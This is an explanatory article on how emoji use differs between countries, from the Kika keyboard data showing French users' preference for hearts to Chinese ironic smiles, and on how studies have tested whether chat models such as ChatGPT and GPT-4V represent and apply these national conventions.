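# How well chat models represent national differences in emoji use and informal writing, and how to test it

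## How emoji use differs between countries

France is the best-known example of national differences in emoji use. In September 2015, smartphone users in France put emoji in about a fifth of their messages, roughly twice the rate in the United States, and they favoured hearts, while people elsewhere favoured faces. The finding has since become a small test case for chat models because ChatGPT left out hearts when a user asked it which emoji go with French people. Judging how well a model represents a country's habits requires evidence of what people there do, and that evidence is enormous in volume but patchier than the French example suggests.

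An emoji is a small picture that phones and computers handle as a character of text, like a letter or a comma. Japanese electronics companies made the first sets in the late 1980s and the 1990s. The Unicode Consortium, a non-profit organisation that gives each character in the world's writing systems a standard number, added emoji to its standard in 2010. BYU Marriott's *More Than a Smiley Face* puts the current official total at 3,953. Each company draws its own version of a face, so sender and recipient may see slightly different expressions. The standard also does not define what a face means in a message or who may politely send it to whom. People settle that through conventions, which are regular ways of expressing something that the members of a group use and recognise.

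Countries can differ in how often people use an emoji, what they mean by it, and when they find it appropriate, and a difference in one doesn't imply a difference in the others. People in Japan send comparatively few hearts. *World's most popular emoji ranking shows something missing from Japan's top picks* (SoraNews24, 2025) attributes this to a norm that hearts are almost exclusively for romantic love, so a Japanese grandmother is unlikely to put one in a birthday message to her grandchild. The plain smiling face differs in meaning, since many young people in China send it as sarcasm. The largest data sets record only how often people use each emoji. A keyboard app, for example, can log that someone sent a heart, but not whether the recipient found it warm, sad or out of place.

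### A month of keyboard data

The French result comes from *Learning from the Ubiquitous Language* (Lu, Ai and colleagues, 2016), which analysed logs from Kika, an emoji keyboard app for Android phones. Because Kika replaces the phone's own keyboard, it records typing in every application, including private messages, whereas Twitter studies include only public posts. The logs run from 1 to 30 September 2015 and cover 3.88 million active users in 212 countries and regions. Those users sent 6.06 billion messages, of which 427 million (7.1%) contained at least one emoji. The researchers kept only the emoji, the time, a scrambled user identifier and the country, which users could choose to give when they registered.

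Of the 1,281 emoji on the keyboard, 119 made up around 90% of all use, and the face with tears of joy (😂) alone made up 15.4%.

Lu and colleagues first ranked emoji in the ten countries with the most users. French users put emoji in 19.8% of their messages, compared with 10.9% in Russia, 9.2% in the United States and between 3.1% and 7.9% in the other seven countries. The French top ten also had more hearts, while the other countries' lists had more faces.

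A top ten leaves out most emoji, so the researchers also measured preference using the descriptive tags that Unicode attaches to each emoji. They added up the uses of all emoji that share a tag, and kept the 141 tags with more than two million uses and the 38 countries with at least two million emoji. They divided each tag's count by the country's total to make countries of different sizes comparable, then tested the resulting share against the tag's share in the combined data of all countries. A country scored +1 for a tag if its share was significantly higher, −1 if significantly lower, and 0 otherwise. To compare two countries, the researchers multiplied their scores for each tag and added up the 141 products. Tags that both countries used more than average, or both used less, therefore raised the similarity, while tags that one used more and the other used less lowered it.

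The countries fell into two groups, one made up of ten Latin American countries and Spain, and the other of the remaining 27. Although Brazilians speak Portuguese, Brazil was grouped with its Spanish-speaking neighbours rather than with Portugal.

This measure is cruder than the size of the dataset suggests. With two million emoji, a country whose share for some tag is 5.04% differs "significantly" from a world average of 5.00%, and it scores the same +1 as a country with a share of 15%. The test also treats every emoji as an independent observation, although one user may account for thousands. The average is also weighted towards the United States, which supplied nearly a third of the users. Although the scores are good evidence of whether a country is above or below the average, they are poor evidence of the size of the difference. For hearts in France, the plain ranking is more persuasive,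 because only a large difference would fill the top ten with hearts.

Lu and colleagues then asked whether culture explains the pattern. They used countries' scores on six dimensions of national culture, a framework that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed from research on workplace values at IBM. Individualism is high where people look after themselves and their immediate family, and low where strong groups protect their members in exchange for loyalty. Long-term orientation is high where people prize perseverance and thrift, and indulgence is high where society lets people enjoy themselves freely. The researchers assigned each emoji a sentiment by running its official tags through LIWC, a program that counts words in emotional and other categories. This left 199 emoji, 141 of them positive and 54 negative. They correlated each country's share of positive and negative emoji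 with its Hofstede scores, for up to 102 countries.

Individualism correlated at 0.24 with the use of positive emoji and at −0.46 with negative ones, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Long-term orientation correlated at 0.41 and −0.47, respectively. Of the 36 correlations the researchers computed, 15 were statistically significant at the usual threshold. Chance alone would produce about two, so it is unlikely to explain them all. A later study of Twitter, *An empirical analysis of emoji usage on Twitter* (2019), found a relationship in the same direction for individualism.

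It is much less clear what the correlations mean. Even the strongest accounts for less than a quarter of the variation between countries. Contrary to what one might expect, people in indulgent societies used fewer positive emoji (−0.46) and more negative ones. Lu and colleagues explain this by saying that such societies restrain negative expression less. That is possible, but the result gives this explanation little support, because it could have accounted for the opposite result too. Counting countries as separate cases is also a problem. Mexico appears among the examples at the more negative end of all five dimensions that gave significant results, and Chile and Colombia appear at four of them. Latin American countries share languages, media and, by the researchers' own clustering, emoji habits, so a single regional style could produce several of the correlations at once. Finally, the sentiment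 scores are based on each emoji's label rather than its use, so people who send a crying face because they are laughing count as sad. Lu and colleagues warn that their correlations do not establish causation, and they name age and gender as possible confounders.

### The most used emoji and the most distinctive one

It is easy to hear "the French prefer hearts" as "the heart is the most used emoji in France". The two claims differ, and small numbers show how. Suppose people in country A and people everywhere else use three emoji at these rates (the figures are invented):

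| Emoji | Country A, per 1,000 emoji | Everywhere else, per 1,000 emoji | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face with tears of joy | 150 | 180 | −30 | 0.8 |
| Red heart | 120 | 60 | +60 | 2.0 |
| Blue heart | 12 | 2 | +10 | 6.0 |

People in country A use the face with tears of joy more than any other emoji, but less than people elsewhere do. A national preference here means an emoji that people in one country use more often than people elsewhere, even if it isn't their most used emoji. The red heart and the blue heart both qualify. The red heart has the largest difference in share between country A and elsewhere, while the blue heart, which is rarely used, has the largest ratio. Which heart is "most distinctive" therefore depends on whether one measures the difference or the ratio. Ratios favor rare emoji, whose small counts also make the ratios unreliable. In a sample of 500 emoji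 from country A, the blue heart's sixfold lead would rest on about six occurrences.

In the Kika data, the heart seems to have been popular nearly everywhere but unusually popular in France. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *The French "heart" emojis, study says* (2016), a summary from one of the universities involved, the French preferred the heart to the face with tears of joy, which ranked first worldwide. The heart ranked second worldwide and heart-eyes third.

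Newer national figures are less detailed. Baidu Japan, which makes the Simeji keyboard app, tallied the most used emoji among its users in 16 countries for the first half of 2025, and SoraNews24 reported the top five for each country. The loudly crying face (😭) came first in 12 countries, including Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom. In France, a different crying face came first, not a heart. Every country except Japan had a heart in its top five. Two emoji appeared only in Japan's top five: the sweat drops (💦), which manga artists have long drawn to show hurry or panic, and the double exclamation mark.

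We can't tell from the tally whether the French still prefer hearts, because a top five gives positions without shares. The French could have a crying face in first place and still send twice as many hearts as anyone else. This account of Baidu's figures also omits sample sizes, and French people who install a Japanese company's keyboard may not resemble other French people. The tally does show that a list of most used emoji distinguishes countries badly, since twelve of the sixteen have the same emoji in first place.

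The crying face has risen on other keyboards too. FlowingData's *Emoji usage and age generations* (2026) describes a New York Times analysis of 665 million emoji that people worldwide typed in 2025 on Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android. The loudly crying face had overtaken the face with tears of joy, largely because young people had decided that the older laughing faces were overused. However, MacRumors' *World Emoji Day 2025* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the red heart ranked first across all countries on a tracker run by the reference site Emojipedia, followed by the checkmark, fire and sparkles. That tracker counts emoji that visitors copy from two websites. People who copy a checkmark are probably decorating a post or a document, since anyone texting a friend can type emoji on a keyboard. The two rankings therefore measure different activities, and the keyboard figures better reflect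 how people use emoji in conversation.

Reference usage, the measured human usage a model is compared with, therefore has to be chosen by year and counting method as well as by country. For example, the strongest evidence for French use of heart emoji is eleven years old.

### How universal is emoji use?

Some researchers look at the same kind of data and stress how little countries differ. *An empirical study of emoji usage on Twitter* (Kejriwal, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examined tens of millions of tweets from October 2016, across 30 languages and 30 countries. In an interview for Popular Science's *The world uses one emoji more than all others. Here's why*, Mayank Kejriwal concluded that "people really are very universal when it comes to emoji usage". Emoji that express emotion ranked first in every language, led by the face with tears of joy, while food and activities ranked in the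 middle. About 100 of the more than 1,700 emoji accounted for most use, according to a summary of the research, *How does the world use emojis?*. Flags, the most openly national emoji, were rarely used outside events such as sports matches. Flags were also the largest but least used category in the Unicode Consortium's figures for 2021, according to The Express Tribune's *Unicode reveals the most and least popular emojis of 2021* (2021).

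Comparisons between distant cultures give this view some support. *Studying Cultural Differences in Emoji Usage across the East and the West* (Guntuku, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared 2014 posts from China and Japan with posts from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. It ranked the 528 emoji that appeared more than 1,000 times and found a correlation of 0.745 between the Eastern and Western rankings, where 1 would mean identical order.

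Kejriwal and colleagues report in their abstract that emoji use depends strongly on language and country. In an interview, Kejriwal says that blue hearts are very popular in the Middle East and red ones in South America, and that people in France and French-speaking Canada use emoji in similar ways. Tweets about family tended to include hearts in Brazil, while few in the United States included any emoji.

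The disagreement is mostly about which quantity to look at. A correlation over hundreds of emoji is high because people everywhere send faces often and filing cabinets rarely, and it can stay high even when one country sends twice as many hearts as its neighbours. Guntuku and colleagues found that agreement also varied by type of emoji, with correlations from 0.383 to 0.807 across Unicode's categories, and that it was lowest for symbols, food and drink, and activities. Countries therefore do share a pattern of emoji use, but it is mainly the broad ordering of common and rare emoji. A chat model that had learned only the worldwide ranking would name most countries' favourite emoji correctly but could not identify how any country differs from the others.

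### The same emoji with a different meaning

How often people use particular emoji may also be converging across countries while the meanings remain different. For *Beyond words*, Tanaltay, Ozturkcan and Kasap (2026) collected about 8.1 million English and 735,000 Turkish posts made on X (formerly Twitter) between June 2016 and June 2021, all written by 33 global brands, such as Coca-Cola and Samsung, or in reply to them. Ordinary users included emoji at similar rates, in 15.1% of Turkish replies and 14.6% of English ones. The brands differed more, using emoji in 28.5% of their Turkish posts and 19.2% of their English ones. The 200 most popular emoji in each language had 128 in common, which accounted for over 80% of emoji use in both languages. The two sets of popular emoji grew more alike over the five years.

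To compare what emoji mean in Turkish and English, Tanaltay and colleagues counted how often each shared emoji appeared in the same post as words for happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, anger and disgust. The proportions for these six emotions form the emoji's profile in each language. They then measured the distance between the two profiles with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the profiles are identical and increases as they differ more. Negative emoji had the most similar profiles (average distance 0.21), followed by positive ones (0.29) and neutral or ambiguous ones such as the upside-down face (0.37). The red heart appeared mostly with words for happiness and surprise in English, but in Turkish it also appeared with words for sadness and disgust, perhaps because people send it as support in hard times.

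That interpretation of the heart emoji is plausible, but the method cannot confirm it. The researchers used different emotion dictionaries for Turkish and English, so any difference in how the dictionaries divide up emotions will look like a difference in emoji use. An emotion word may also be unrelated to the heart in the same post. For example, someone complaining to a phone company may be disgusted with the company but add a heart out of fondness for the person they are tagging.

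Guntuku and colleagues first compared emoji meanings across countries without using emotion dictionaries. They used Word2Vec, a program that represents each word or emoji as a point in an abstract space based on the words around it, so emoji used in similar sentences land close together. They trained it separately for each country and checked whether pairs of emoji that were close together in one country were also close together in another. The correlation was 0.59 between East and West, and 0.65 to 0.79 among the three Western countries. Emoji meanings were therefore more alike within the West than between East and West, though East and West still shared them to some extent.

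They then checked which emoji lay nearest to groups of related words. Emoji for anger matched well across the two cultures (0.74), as did emoji for eating and drinking (0.70), but emoji for friendship hardly matched (0.11). Food emoji still differed somewhat, with rice bowls and ramen near the eating words in the East and meat near them in the West. The game controller was prominent among Western leisure emoji but missing from the Eastern ones, which the researchers link to China's ban on game consoles, in force until 2015. They call their explanations for some of the other gaps "at best speculative".

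All of these figures use posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform, for China and posts from Twitter for every other country, so differences between China and the other countries can't be separated from differences between the platforms. Comparing Japan alone with the West would have avoided this problem, since the Japanese posts also came from Twitter, but the main East-West figures average Japan with China.

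In *Individual differences in emoji comprehension*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed the same 24 emoji to 270 English and 253 Chinese adults. The emoji covered six facial expressions, each in the versions drawn by Apple, Android, Windows and the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Participants chose one of six labels for each face. English participants called the sad face "sad" between 91% and 99% of the time, depending on the version, compared with 56% to 62% for Chinese participants. The gap was small for the happy face, at 95% to 99% for English participants and 90% to 95% for Chinese participants.

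Chen and colleagues report these percentages as accuracy, but Ruth Filik, one of the researchers, said the results reflect how often participants labelled an emoji as the researchers had (quoted in Storey, 2024, *Study Shows People Read Emojis Differently*). A Chinese reader who takes the sad face for something else may be reading it as their friends intend it. On WeChat's drawings, the Chinese participants agreed with the researchers more often than the English did for anger (82% against 74%), surprise (84% against 79%) and disgust (63% against 50%). Chen and colleagues concluded that platform did not account for the cultural gap, but their test could hardly have shown otherwise, because both groups saw all four platforms' versions. The reversal on WeChat suggests that familiarity with a particular drawing matters for some emotions.

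The labels also did not cover the best-known Chinese convention, using the smile for sarcasm. Chen and colleagues mention that people in China often use it this way, but "sarcastic" was not among the six choices, so a participant who knew that use would still have ticked "happy".

### Whose usage counts as a country's

Shi (2026), in *People's Views on Smiley Emoji on WeChat Platform, Positive Emotion and Sarcasm*, asked Chinese participants to rate WeChat's smile for sarcasm and joy on a scale from 1 to 5, and the ratings differed by age. The 21 participants aged 18 to 25 gave it 4.29 for sarcasm and 2.05 for joy, while the 8 participants over 40 gave it 1.25 for sarcasm and 4.63 for joy. The groups are too small for the exact figures to be very reliable, but the gap is very wide and fits other work on WeChat. In *Is there an intergenerational discrepancy in the comprehension and aesthetic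 preference*, older people often read one emoji as "goodbye", while younger people took it to mean speechlessness or the end of a friendship.

Shi also collected rare evidence on appropriateness by asking 29 participants what they would tell someone unfamiliar with each emoji. Thirteen advised against using the smile, and 13 against the waving "bye" face, unless the sender was very sure of what they meant. Shi gives the example of a teacher who praises a student and adds a smile, which the student takes as mockery. The teacher meant the smile sincerely, so a statement like "in China the smile is sarcastic" would mislead anyone writing to that teacher.

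Age also affects the French finding. Kika surveyed its users and found that 74.3% were under 25 and 68.3% were female. Lu and colleagues assumed this did not contribute to the differences between countries, but could not check. If Kika attracted more teenage girls in France than in Russia, their preferences would account for some of the French preference for hearts. The safest description is that young French people who had installed an emoji keyboard in 2015 favoured hearts more than similar people elsewhere did.

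Country, language and culture overlap, and researchers often use one as a proxy for another because it is the one they can measure. Tanaltay and colleagues treat English as a proxy for a Western, individualistic culture, although a post in English may come from Lagos or Delhi. They acknowledge that this hides the variety among the people who write in English. Guntuku and colleagues fixed both language and place, for instance by keeping only English posts from the United States. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out Americans who post in Spanish. It also discards much of the data, since only 17.5 million of 82.6 million Japanese-language posts had a usable location in Japan.

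No single way of grouping users fits every case. French speakers in Canada and France resemble each other, which supports grouping by language, but Brazilians resemble their neighbours more than they resemble the Portuguese, which supports grouping by region. Culture, in the sense of a shared way of life, may match language, region or neither, and a phone's settings don't reveal it. A claim about "French users" could concern people in France, people who write French, or people who grew up with French habits, and evidence about one of these groups applies only partly to the others.

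### How a chat model arrives at an emoji

A chat model picks up these habits in two stages. In pretraining, it computes a probability for every possible next token in passages from a very large collection of writing, and training adjusts it to make the token that actually came next more probable. A token may be a word, a piece of a word, or an emoji or part of one. In post-training, developers train the model further on example answers and on ratings of its answers, which turns it into a chat assistant and also shifts the probabilities, for instance towards emoji that the raters liked. When the model writes a reply, it computes these probabilities again for each token, and a separate rule picks one. Suppose that after "bonne nuit" a model gives the red heart a probability of 0.40, a kissing face 0.35 and a moon 0.25. If the rule always picks the most probable token, every reply ends in a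 heart. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, 40% of replies end in a heart and 25% in a moon. Chat services usually pick at random, often after adjusting a setting called temperature, which at low values makes the likely tokens even more likely. Two services can therefore run the same model and send hearts at quite different rates.

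## What models say when asked about a country's emoji

The simplest way to find out what a chat model has learned about a country's emoji is to ask it. In *Emojis Decoded*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT about French users, and the claim that it overlooks their use of heart emoji comes from that test. The final version was published in June 2025, but the French result was already in the preprint of early 2024, so it describes ChatGPT when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

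The researchers tested whether ChatGPT could replace the people who label emoji for academic studies. It did well on general meanings. It labelled the 50 most used emoji as positive, neutral or negative, and disagreed with human annotators about only one, the flushed face. It did worse on a meaning specific to one community. When asked about the purple heart, ChatGPT wrote about compassion and luxury, whereas Emojipedia's editors note that Twitter users often send it when they write about the Korean band BTS.

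### Ten emoji for the French

Zhou and colleagues tested what ChatGPT had learned about particular groups by asking it the same question about each one, beginning "Could you output 10 emojis that are associated with". The groups were French users, female users, male users, people posting under three Twitter hashtags, and users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers compared each answer with a list from earlier research of the emojis the group actually used. The French list came from the 2015 Kika keyboard data, which two of the researchers, Xuan Lu and Wei Ai, had helped to analyse.

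The recorded French list contained several hearts, along with the face with tears of joy. ChatGPT's list included a croissant and a tower. Unicode has no Eiffel Tower emoji, so people use the Tokyo Tower emoji instead. Zhou and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had missed the French preference for hearts.

ChatGPT's other answers were closer to the recorded lists. Its list and the recorded one both included a football for men and cherry blossom for women. For GitHub, the two lists shared seven emoji. For #TheLastDance, the hashtag of a documentary series about the basketball player Michael Jordan, ChatGPT listed basketballs but left out the goat, which fans use to mean "greatest of all time". Zhou and colleagues inferred that ChatGPT relies on stereotypes, and that these work fairly well for gender, hashtags and platforms but not for countries.

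That is a broad conclusion to draw from France alone. The researchers tried only one wording, compared the lists by eye and calculated no statistics. They also set the temperature to 0.7 for their qualitative tests, so ChatGPT might have given a somewhat different list of ten emoji if they had asked again.

The wording of the prompt is a more serious problem. Zhou and colleagues say they asked for the most used emoji, but their template asks for emoji "associated with" a group. The croissant emoji is a reasonable answer to that question, and a French person who never sends it might give the same answer. The researchers then scored ChatGPT's answer against the emoji French people sent most often, although the template hadn't asked for those.

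In the same paper, ChatGPT correctly explained that a goat emoji in a tweet about the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo meant "greatest of all time", yet it left the goat off its list for Michael Jordan. It could therefore leave out a convention it was able to explain, so the missing hearts don't show that it had learned nothing about French usage.

The croissant may not reflect a view of the French in particular, either. *How Good Is GPT's "Emojinal Intelligence"?* compared posts written by GPT-3.5 with tweets people wrote in US English. The people used more faces and hearts, while GPT-3.5 used more emoji that literally depicted the post's subject. A model that does this will answer a question about France with French things, just as it would answer one about gardening with flowers.

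### Why stereotypes seemed to work for men and women

The better results for gender are partly due to the human lists used for comparison. *Through a Gender Lens* (2017), the study of Android users that supplied them, found that faces and hearts made up about 76% of emoji use among both women and men. A football is therefore unlikely to be one of the emoji men send most, and belongs on a list of distinctive emoji instead. The French list, by contrast, seems to rank the most used emoji, since it includes the face with tears of joy, which was popular everywhere.

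This matters because most stereotypes are about differences. Men often send the face with tears of joy, for example, but it isn't a stereotype about them. A stereotyped answer is therefore more likely to match a list of distinctive emoji than a list of common ones. This makes the contrast between gender and country less convincing, although ChatGPT's answer about France still does poorly by either measure, since hearts were both common and distinctive there.

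Zhou and colleagues also judged the groups by different standards. ChatGPT's GitHub list included a penguin, the mascot of the Linux operating system, and a snake, for the programming language Python. The researchers counted these extra emoji in ChatGPT's favour because they suit the site. But an emoji's association with a site, like the croissant's with France, doesn't show that people there use it.

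Gender stereotypes also fail for some emoji. In the Android data, hearts made up a larger share of the emoji that men sent (19.4%) than of those that women sent (17.6%), contrary to the stereotype. The conclusion that stereotypes work for gender therefore depends on which emoji one checks.

### When the stereotype is also true

A stereotype here is a symbol that people link with a country, whether or not people there use it. Some stereotypes match usage, and the French heart may be one of them. When the University of Michigan School of Information announced the Kika results, it described the hearts as "in line with perceptions of the culture" of the "romantic French".

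The heart is therefore an awkward test case. A model that answers the French question with hearts may have learned this from French messages, but it could equally have relied on the reputation of the French for romance or on the many news articles about the Kika study. It might even have listed the world's favourite emoji, which include the heart, without taking France into account.

A more revealing test would use emoji that people in a country use unusually often but that outsiders don't connect with it. The double exclamation mark is a good candidate because it set Japan apart in Baidu's keyboard figures but, unlike sushi, is hardly a symbol of the country.

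### ChatGPT in the role of a French user

Zhou and colleagues ran a second test that avoids the word "associated". They gave GPT-4 the text of 5,000 English tweets, five worked examples and a list of 20 permitted emoji, and had it choose an emoji for each tweet. They told it to act as an American Twitter user in one run and as a French one in another, for which they translated the instructions and the tweets into French.

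Answering as a French user, GPT-4 chose its most common emoji 620 times and its tenth most common 192 times. When it answered as an American, the figures were 605 and 207. The researchers judged the overall distributions similar and concluded that ChatGPT "lacks awareness" of how emoji use varies between countries.

The method could detect a difference between groups, which gives that conclusion some support. When the researchers told GPT-4 to act as a woman and then as a man, it changed its choice of emoji for 1,110 of the 5,000 tweets, and it chose the two-hearts emoji more often as a woman. The permitted list therefore included hearts, and a French preference for them could have shown up.

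But the design also made the results for the two countries more alike. In both runs, GPT-4 chose from the same 20 emoji for the same tweets, and a tweet's subject limits which emoji make sense. French users stood out in the Kika data partly because they used emoji so often, a difference that can't appear when every tweet must get an emoji. No French people did the same task, so we don't know how far apart the two distributions should have been.

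GPT-4 was also poor at this task in general. When it wasn't assigned a role, it chose the same emoji as the tweet's author only 22% of the time. FastText, a much simpler program that learned the task from examples, was right 43% of the time. A model that misses the author's choice this often is unlikely to reproduce a finer difference between two groups of authors.

Together, the two French tests make it likely that ChatGPT did not volunteer French habits in 2023 or early 2024. They don't show whether it could have described those habits if asked which emoji French people send more often than others.

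### Chinese meanings and leading prompts

The same paper contains better evidence that the wording matters. Zhou and colleagues chose emoji with special meanings on Chinese social media and asked GPT models to explain them. One was the slightly smiling face, which many young people in China send ironically. Another was the pill, whose Mandarin name, *yàowán*, sounds like a phrase meaning that something is about to end badly. They also tried the doge, a dog's face that marks a joke, and a cow followed by a beer mug, whose Mandarin names together sound like slang for "awesome". They wrote the prompts in English or Chinese, with or without a mention of Chinese pop culture.

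When the researchers wrote only "Explain" and the emoji, the models tended to describe the picture or repeat its official name, and explained the smiling face as friendly. When asked about the smile "in the context of Chinese pop culture", the models gave the ironic meaning, whether the prompt was in English or Chinese. Answers in Chinese were generally more useful. For one emoji, the English answer mentioned only briefly that people might use it ironically, while the Chinese answer described several situations in which they do.

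The pill emoji took more prompting. The model gave the right explanation only after several turns, during which the researchers themselves brought up the pun on *yàowán*. Before that, it had linked the emoji to the red and blue pills in the film *The Matrix* and wrongly stated that this was a common use on Chinese social media. The film's pills are a familiar reference in English, so the model may have applied a meaning from one culture to another, but the researchers did not test where the error came from.

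The models had evidently learned the ironic use of the smile emoji and could describe it when a prompt pointed them to China. But the researchers supplied the key fact about the pill emoji, so the model's final answer mostly shows that it could use a hint.

It's also hard to tell how reliable the successes are, because Zhou and colleagues listed only emoji with a special Chinese meaning and none that people in China use much as everyone else does. A model that offers a hidden meaning whenever a prompt mentions Chinese pop culture would do well on this list but mislead people about most other emoji. The *Matrix* answer suggests that this could happen.

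The bare prompt is closer to what a chat model user would write. Someone who receives a smile from a Chinese colleague and finds it odd will probably paste it in and ask what it means. Anyone who knows to ask about Chinese pop culture already has part of the answer. The "correct" answer also needs a qualification about age, since in Shi's small survey the participants over 40 read WeChat's smile as sincere.

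Some Chinese emoji are not in the Unicode standard, so users can only show them to a model as pictures. The researchers tested two of these, "broken" and "onlooker", on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Even when prompted in Chinese, GPT-4V gave made-up meanings until the prompt also mentioned Chinese pop culture.

### GPT-4V and Japanese symbols

Lyu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. LMMs*, tested GPT-4V on a much larger scale. They showed pictures of 1,289 emoji to the version available in December 2023 and asked it six times per emoji for one accurate word. They then compared its words with those people had given for the same emoji in an earlier study.

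To measure disagreement, they turned the words into points in an abstract space, much as Guntuku and colleagues had done with emoji. For each emoji, they calculated the distance between the centre of the human words and the centre of GPT-4V's words. The distances were smallest for hearts, activities and nature, and largest for astrological signs, religious symbols, and Japanese symbols and objects.

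The human participants were English-speaking residents of the United States, so this result doesn't measure how badly GPT-4V understands Japan. Unicode's Japanese symbols include a button bearing the character for "reserved", which few Americans can read. If GPT-4V had named it correctly and the Americans had guessed, the distance would have been large even though GPT-4V was right.

Lyu and colleagues have a second piece of evidence that doesn't depend on the Americans. They measured how much GPT-4V's own answers for an emoji varied:

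spread = Σ f(v) × [1 − cos(v, v\*)]

Here v\* is the word GPT-4V gave most often, f(v) is how often it gave the word v, and cos(v, v\*) is the similarity of the two words, which is 1 if they are identical. Suppose it answers "leaf" four times out of six and "badge" twice, and the words have a similarity of 0.4. With f(v) as a share of the answers, the spread is 2/6 × (1 − 0.4), or 0.2. If it had answered "leaf" all six times, the spread would be 0.

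GPT-4V's answers generally varied less than people's did, but its answers for Japanese symbols and objects were unusually scattered. The researchers looked into why and found that GPT-4V often misread these emoji. That is decent evidence of a weakness, although they don't report how many it got wrong. They suggest that the cause is training data drawn mainly from English, which is plausible but unconfirmed, since they tested only one model and could not inspect its training data.

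Naming a symbol is also a different skill from knowing how people use it. A model could correctly call the sweat drops "water" and still not know that people in Japan send them to show hurry or panic. The study shows that GPT-4V had trouble recognising some Japanese pictures, but gives little evidence of whether the model had learned how people in Japan use them.

### GPT-4o and irony on Weibo

Two of the researchers behind the GPT-4V study later studied irony. *Irony in Emojis* (Zheng, Lyu and Luo, 2025) compared irony ratings by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with how people used 82 emoji on the Chinese platform Weibo. The Weibo data came from an existing collection of over 8,700 posts, about 3,000 of which contained emoji. Five postgraduate students, all native Chinese speakers, had rated each post from 1 (not ironic) to 5 (strongly ironic).

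Zheng and colleagues gave each emoji an irony score, which is the average rating of the posts it appeared in. The kiss emoji, for instance, appeared in 27 posts. Of these, 23 were rated 1, two were rated 2 and two were rated 3, so its score is (23 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 3) / 27, or 1.22.

They then showed GPT-4o each emoji as a picture, told it to imagine being a social media user, and asked it to rate from 1 to 11 how likely it would be to use the emoji if it intended to be ironic. They asked three times per emoji and converted the ratings to the five-point scale. GPT-4o's ratings averaged 2.21, compared with 1.73 for the Weibo posts. The correlation between the two rankings of emoji was 0.28, statistically significant but weak.

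The researchers conclude that GPT-4o overestimates how ironic emoji are. The comparison can't really show this, because the two sides answer different questions. The Weibo score reflects how ironic posts are when they contain a given emoji. GPT-4o had to start from an intention to be ironic and say how likely it was to choose that emoji. The two can rank emoji in opposite orders, as these invented figures for 1,000 ironic and 9,000 sincere posts show:

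| | Smirk | Wilted rose |
|---|---|---|
| Ironic posts containing it | 300 | 20 |
| Sincere posts containing it | 2,700 | 5 |
| Share of ironic posts that contain it | 30% | 2% |
| Share of posts containing it that are ironic | 10% | 80% |

People who want to be ironic are far more likely to use the smirk than the rose, but the rose is a far better sign that a post is ironic. Even a model that had learned both facts would disagree with the Weibo scores if it answered the question as asked.

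The difference in averages means even less. The students rated 88% of the posts 1 or 2, so the human scores are near the bottom of the scale. There is also no basis for equating a rating of 4 out of 11 for a likely choice with a post that is "unlikely ironic". The irony attributed to emoji in these scores may also come entirely from the words around them.

The prompt never mentioned China. It asked GPT-4o to rate emoji for an unspecified "social media user", and the researchers scored its answers against Chinese posts. They acknowledge that cultural differences may explain part of the gap, but they didn't compare the answers with English posts. We therefore can't tell from this study whether GPT-4o would have matched American usage any better, or whether it could have described Chinese usage if asked.

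Zheng and colleagues varied the age and gender of the imagined user. Gender made little difference to GPT-4o's irony ratings, but the ratings fell on average as the user's age rose. This fits the evidence that younger people use emoji more ironically, but it also fits the stereotype that older people take everything literally. Without human scores for each age group, we can't tell whether GPT-4o reproduced the size of the gap or only its direction.

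### No repeats on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these tests on a model released in 2026. Anyone can quickly ask a current model the French question, but a better answer would be harder to interpret now than in 2024. *Emojis Decoded* has been public for nearly three years and includes both the question and the answer that ChatGPT should have given. A newer model may have been trained on that passage in pretraining, so it could name hearts for France without being any better at describing emoji use in Portugal or Peru.

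## What models write when no country is named

Far more people ask a chat model for a birthday message or a reply to a colleague than ask it which emoji the French prefer. When the user doesn't name a country, the model still has to follow some group's conventions. A model that describes a convention correctly may still not follow it in such a message.

Knowing and using come apart because a model computes each token from the text it has so far. A question about French emoji contains the word "French", which makes facts about France more probable. A request from someone in Lyon may contain only a street name or the name of a shop. To write a suitable emoji, the model has to infer the country from such clues, it must have learned the country's convention, and the inference has to change what it writes. Ideally, the probability of an emoji would be

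P(emoji | conversation) = Σ P(emoji | conversation, country) × P(country | conversation)

where the sum runs over countries. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that the user is French and 20% that they are American, and would end the message with a heart half the time for a French user and a fifth of the time for an American (the figures are invented). It should then add a heart to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 44% of its replies. If it adds one to only 20%, it is writing for an American, even if it would answer "France" when asked where the user lives.

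### Clues to a user's country

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) state this ideal for answers in general in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*. They test models against it using units of measurement rather than emoji. Units are official, so each question has a right answer. For example, a thermometer reading should be given as 40 °C to a user in France and 104 °F to one in the United States.

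The researchers wrote short English conversations between a user and a chatbot, each ending in a question about a picture, such as "What is the temperature?". They made versions of each conversation for up to ten countries (Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US), changing only the clues to the user's country. A French user might mention buying a thermometer from Fnac.com or give a phone number in the French format. Each version contained no clue, one clue, two clues, or a plain statement such as "I am from France". In all, 3,672 conversations concerned temperature, distance, speed, room size or price. The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.2 11B and several sizes of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, and separately asked the models which country the user came from.

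With one clue, the best model in each family named the right country around 80% of the time, and with two clues it was almost always right. The models' choice of units improved much more slowly and still lagged with both clues. Stating the country outright narrowed the gap for every family except Llama. The prompt asked for an answer in line with the user's background. Real users seldom add that instruction, so models may adapt their answers less in everyday use.

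The models did much better when the researchers told them to work out the user's background before answering. They then used the right units at least as often as they had guessed the right country. The instruction contained no facts about France or Japan, so the models must already have learned the units and failed to apply them. The gap also depended on model size. Gemini's was very small after a single clue, while the smaller Qwen and Gemma models still had a large one even with the extra instruction. Larger models that reason before they answer would therefore probably do well on this test.

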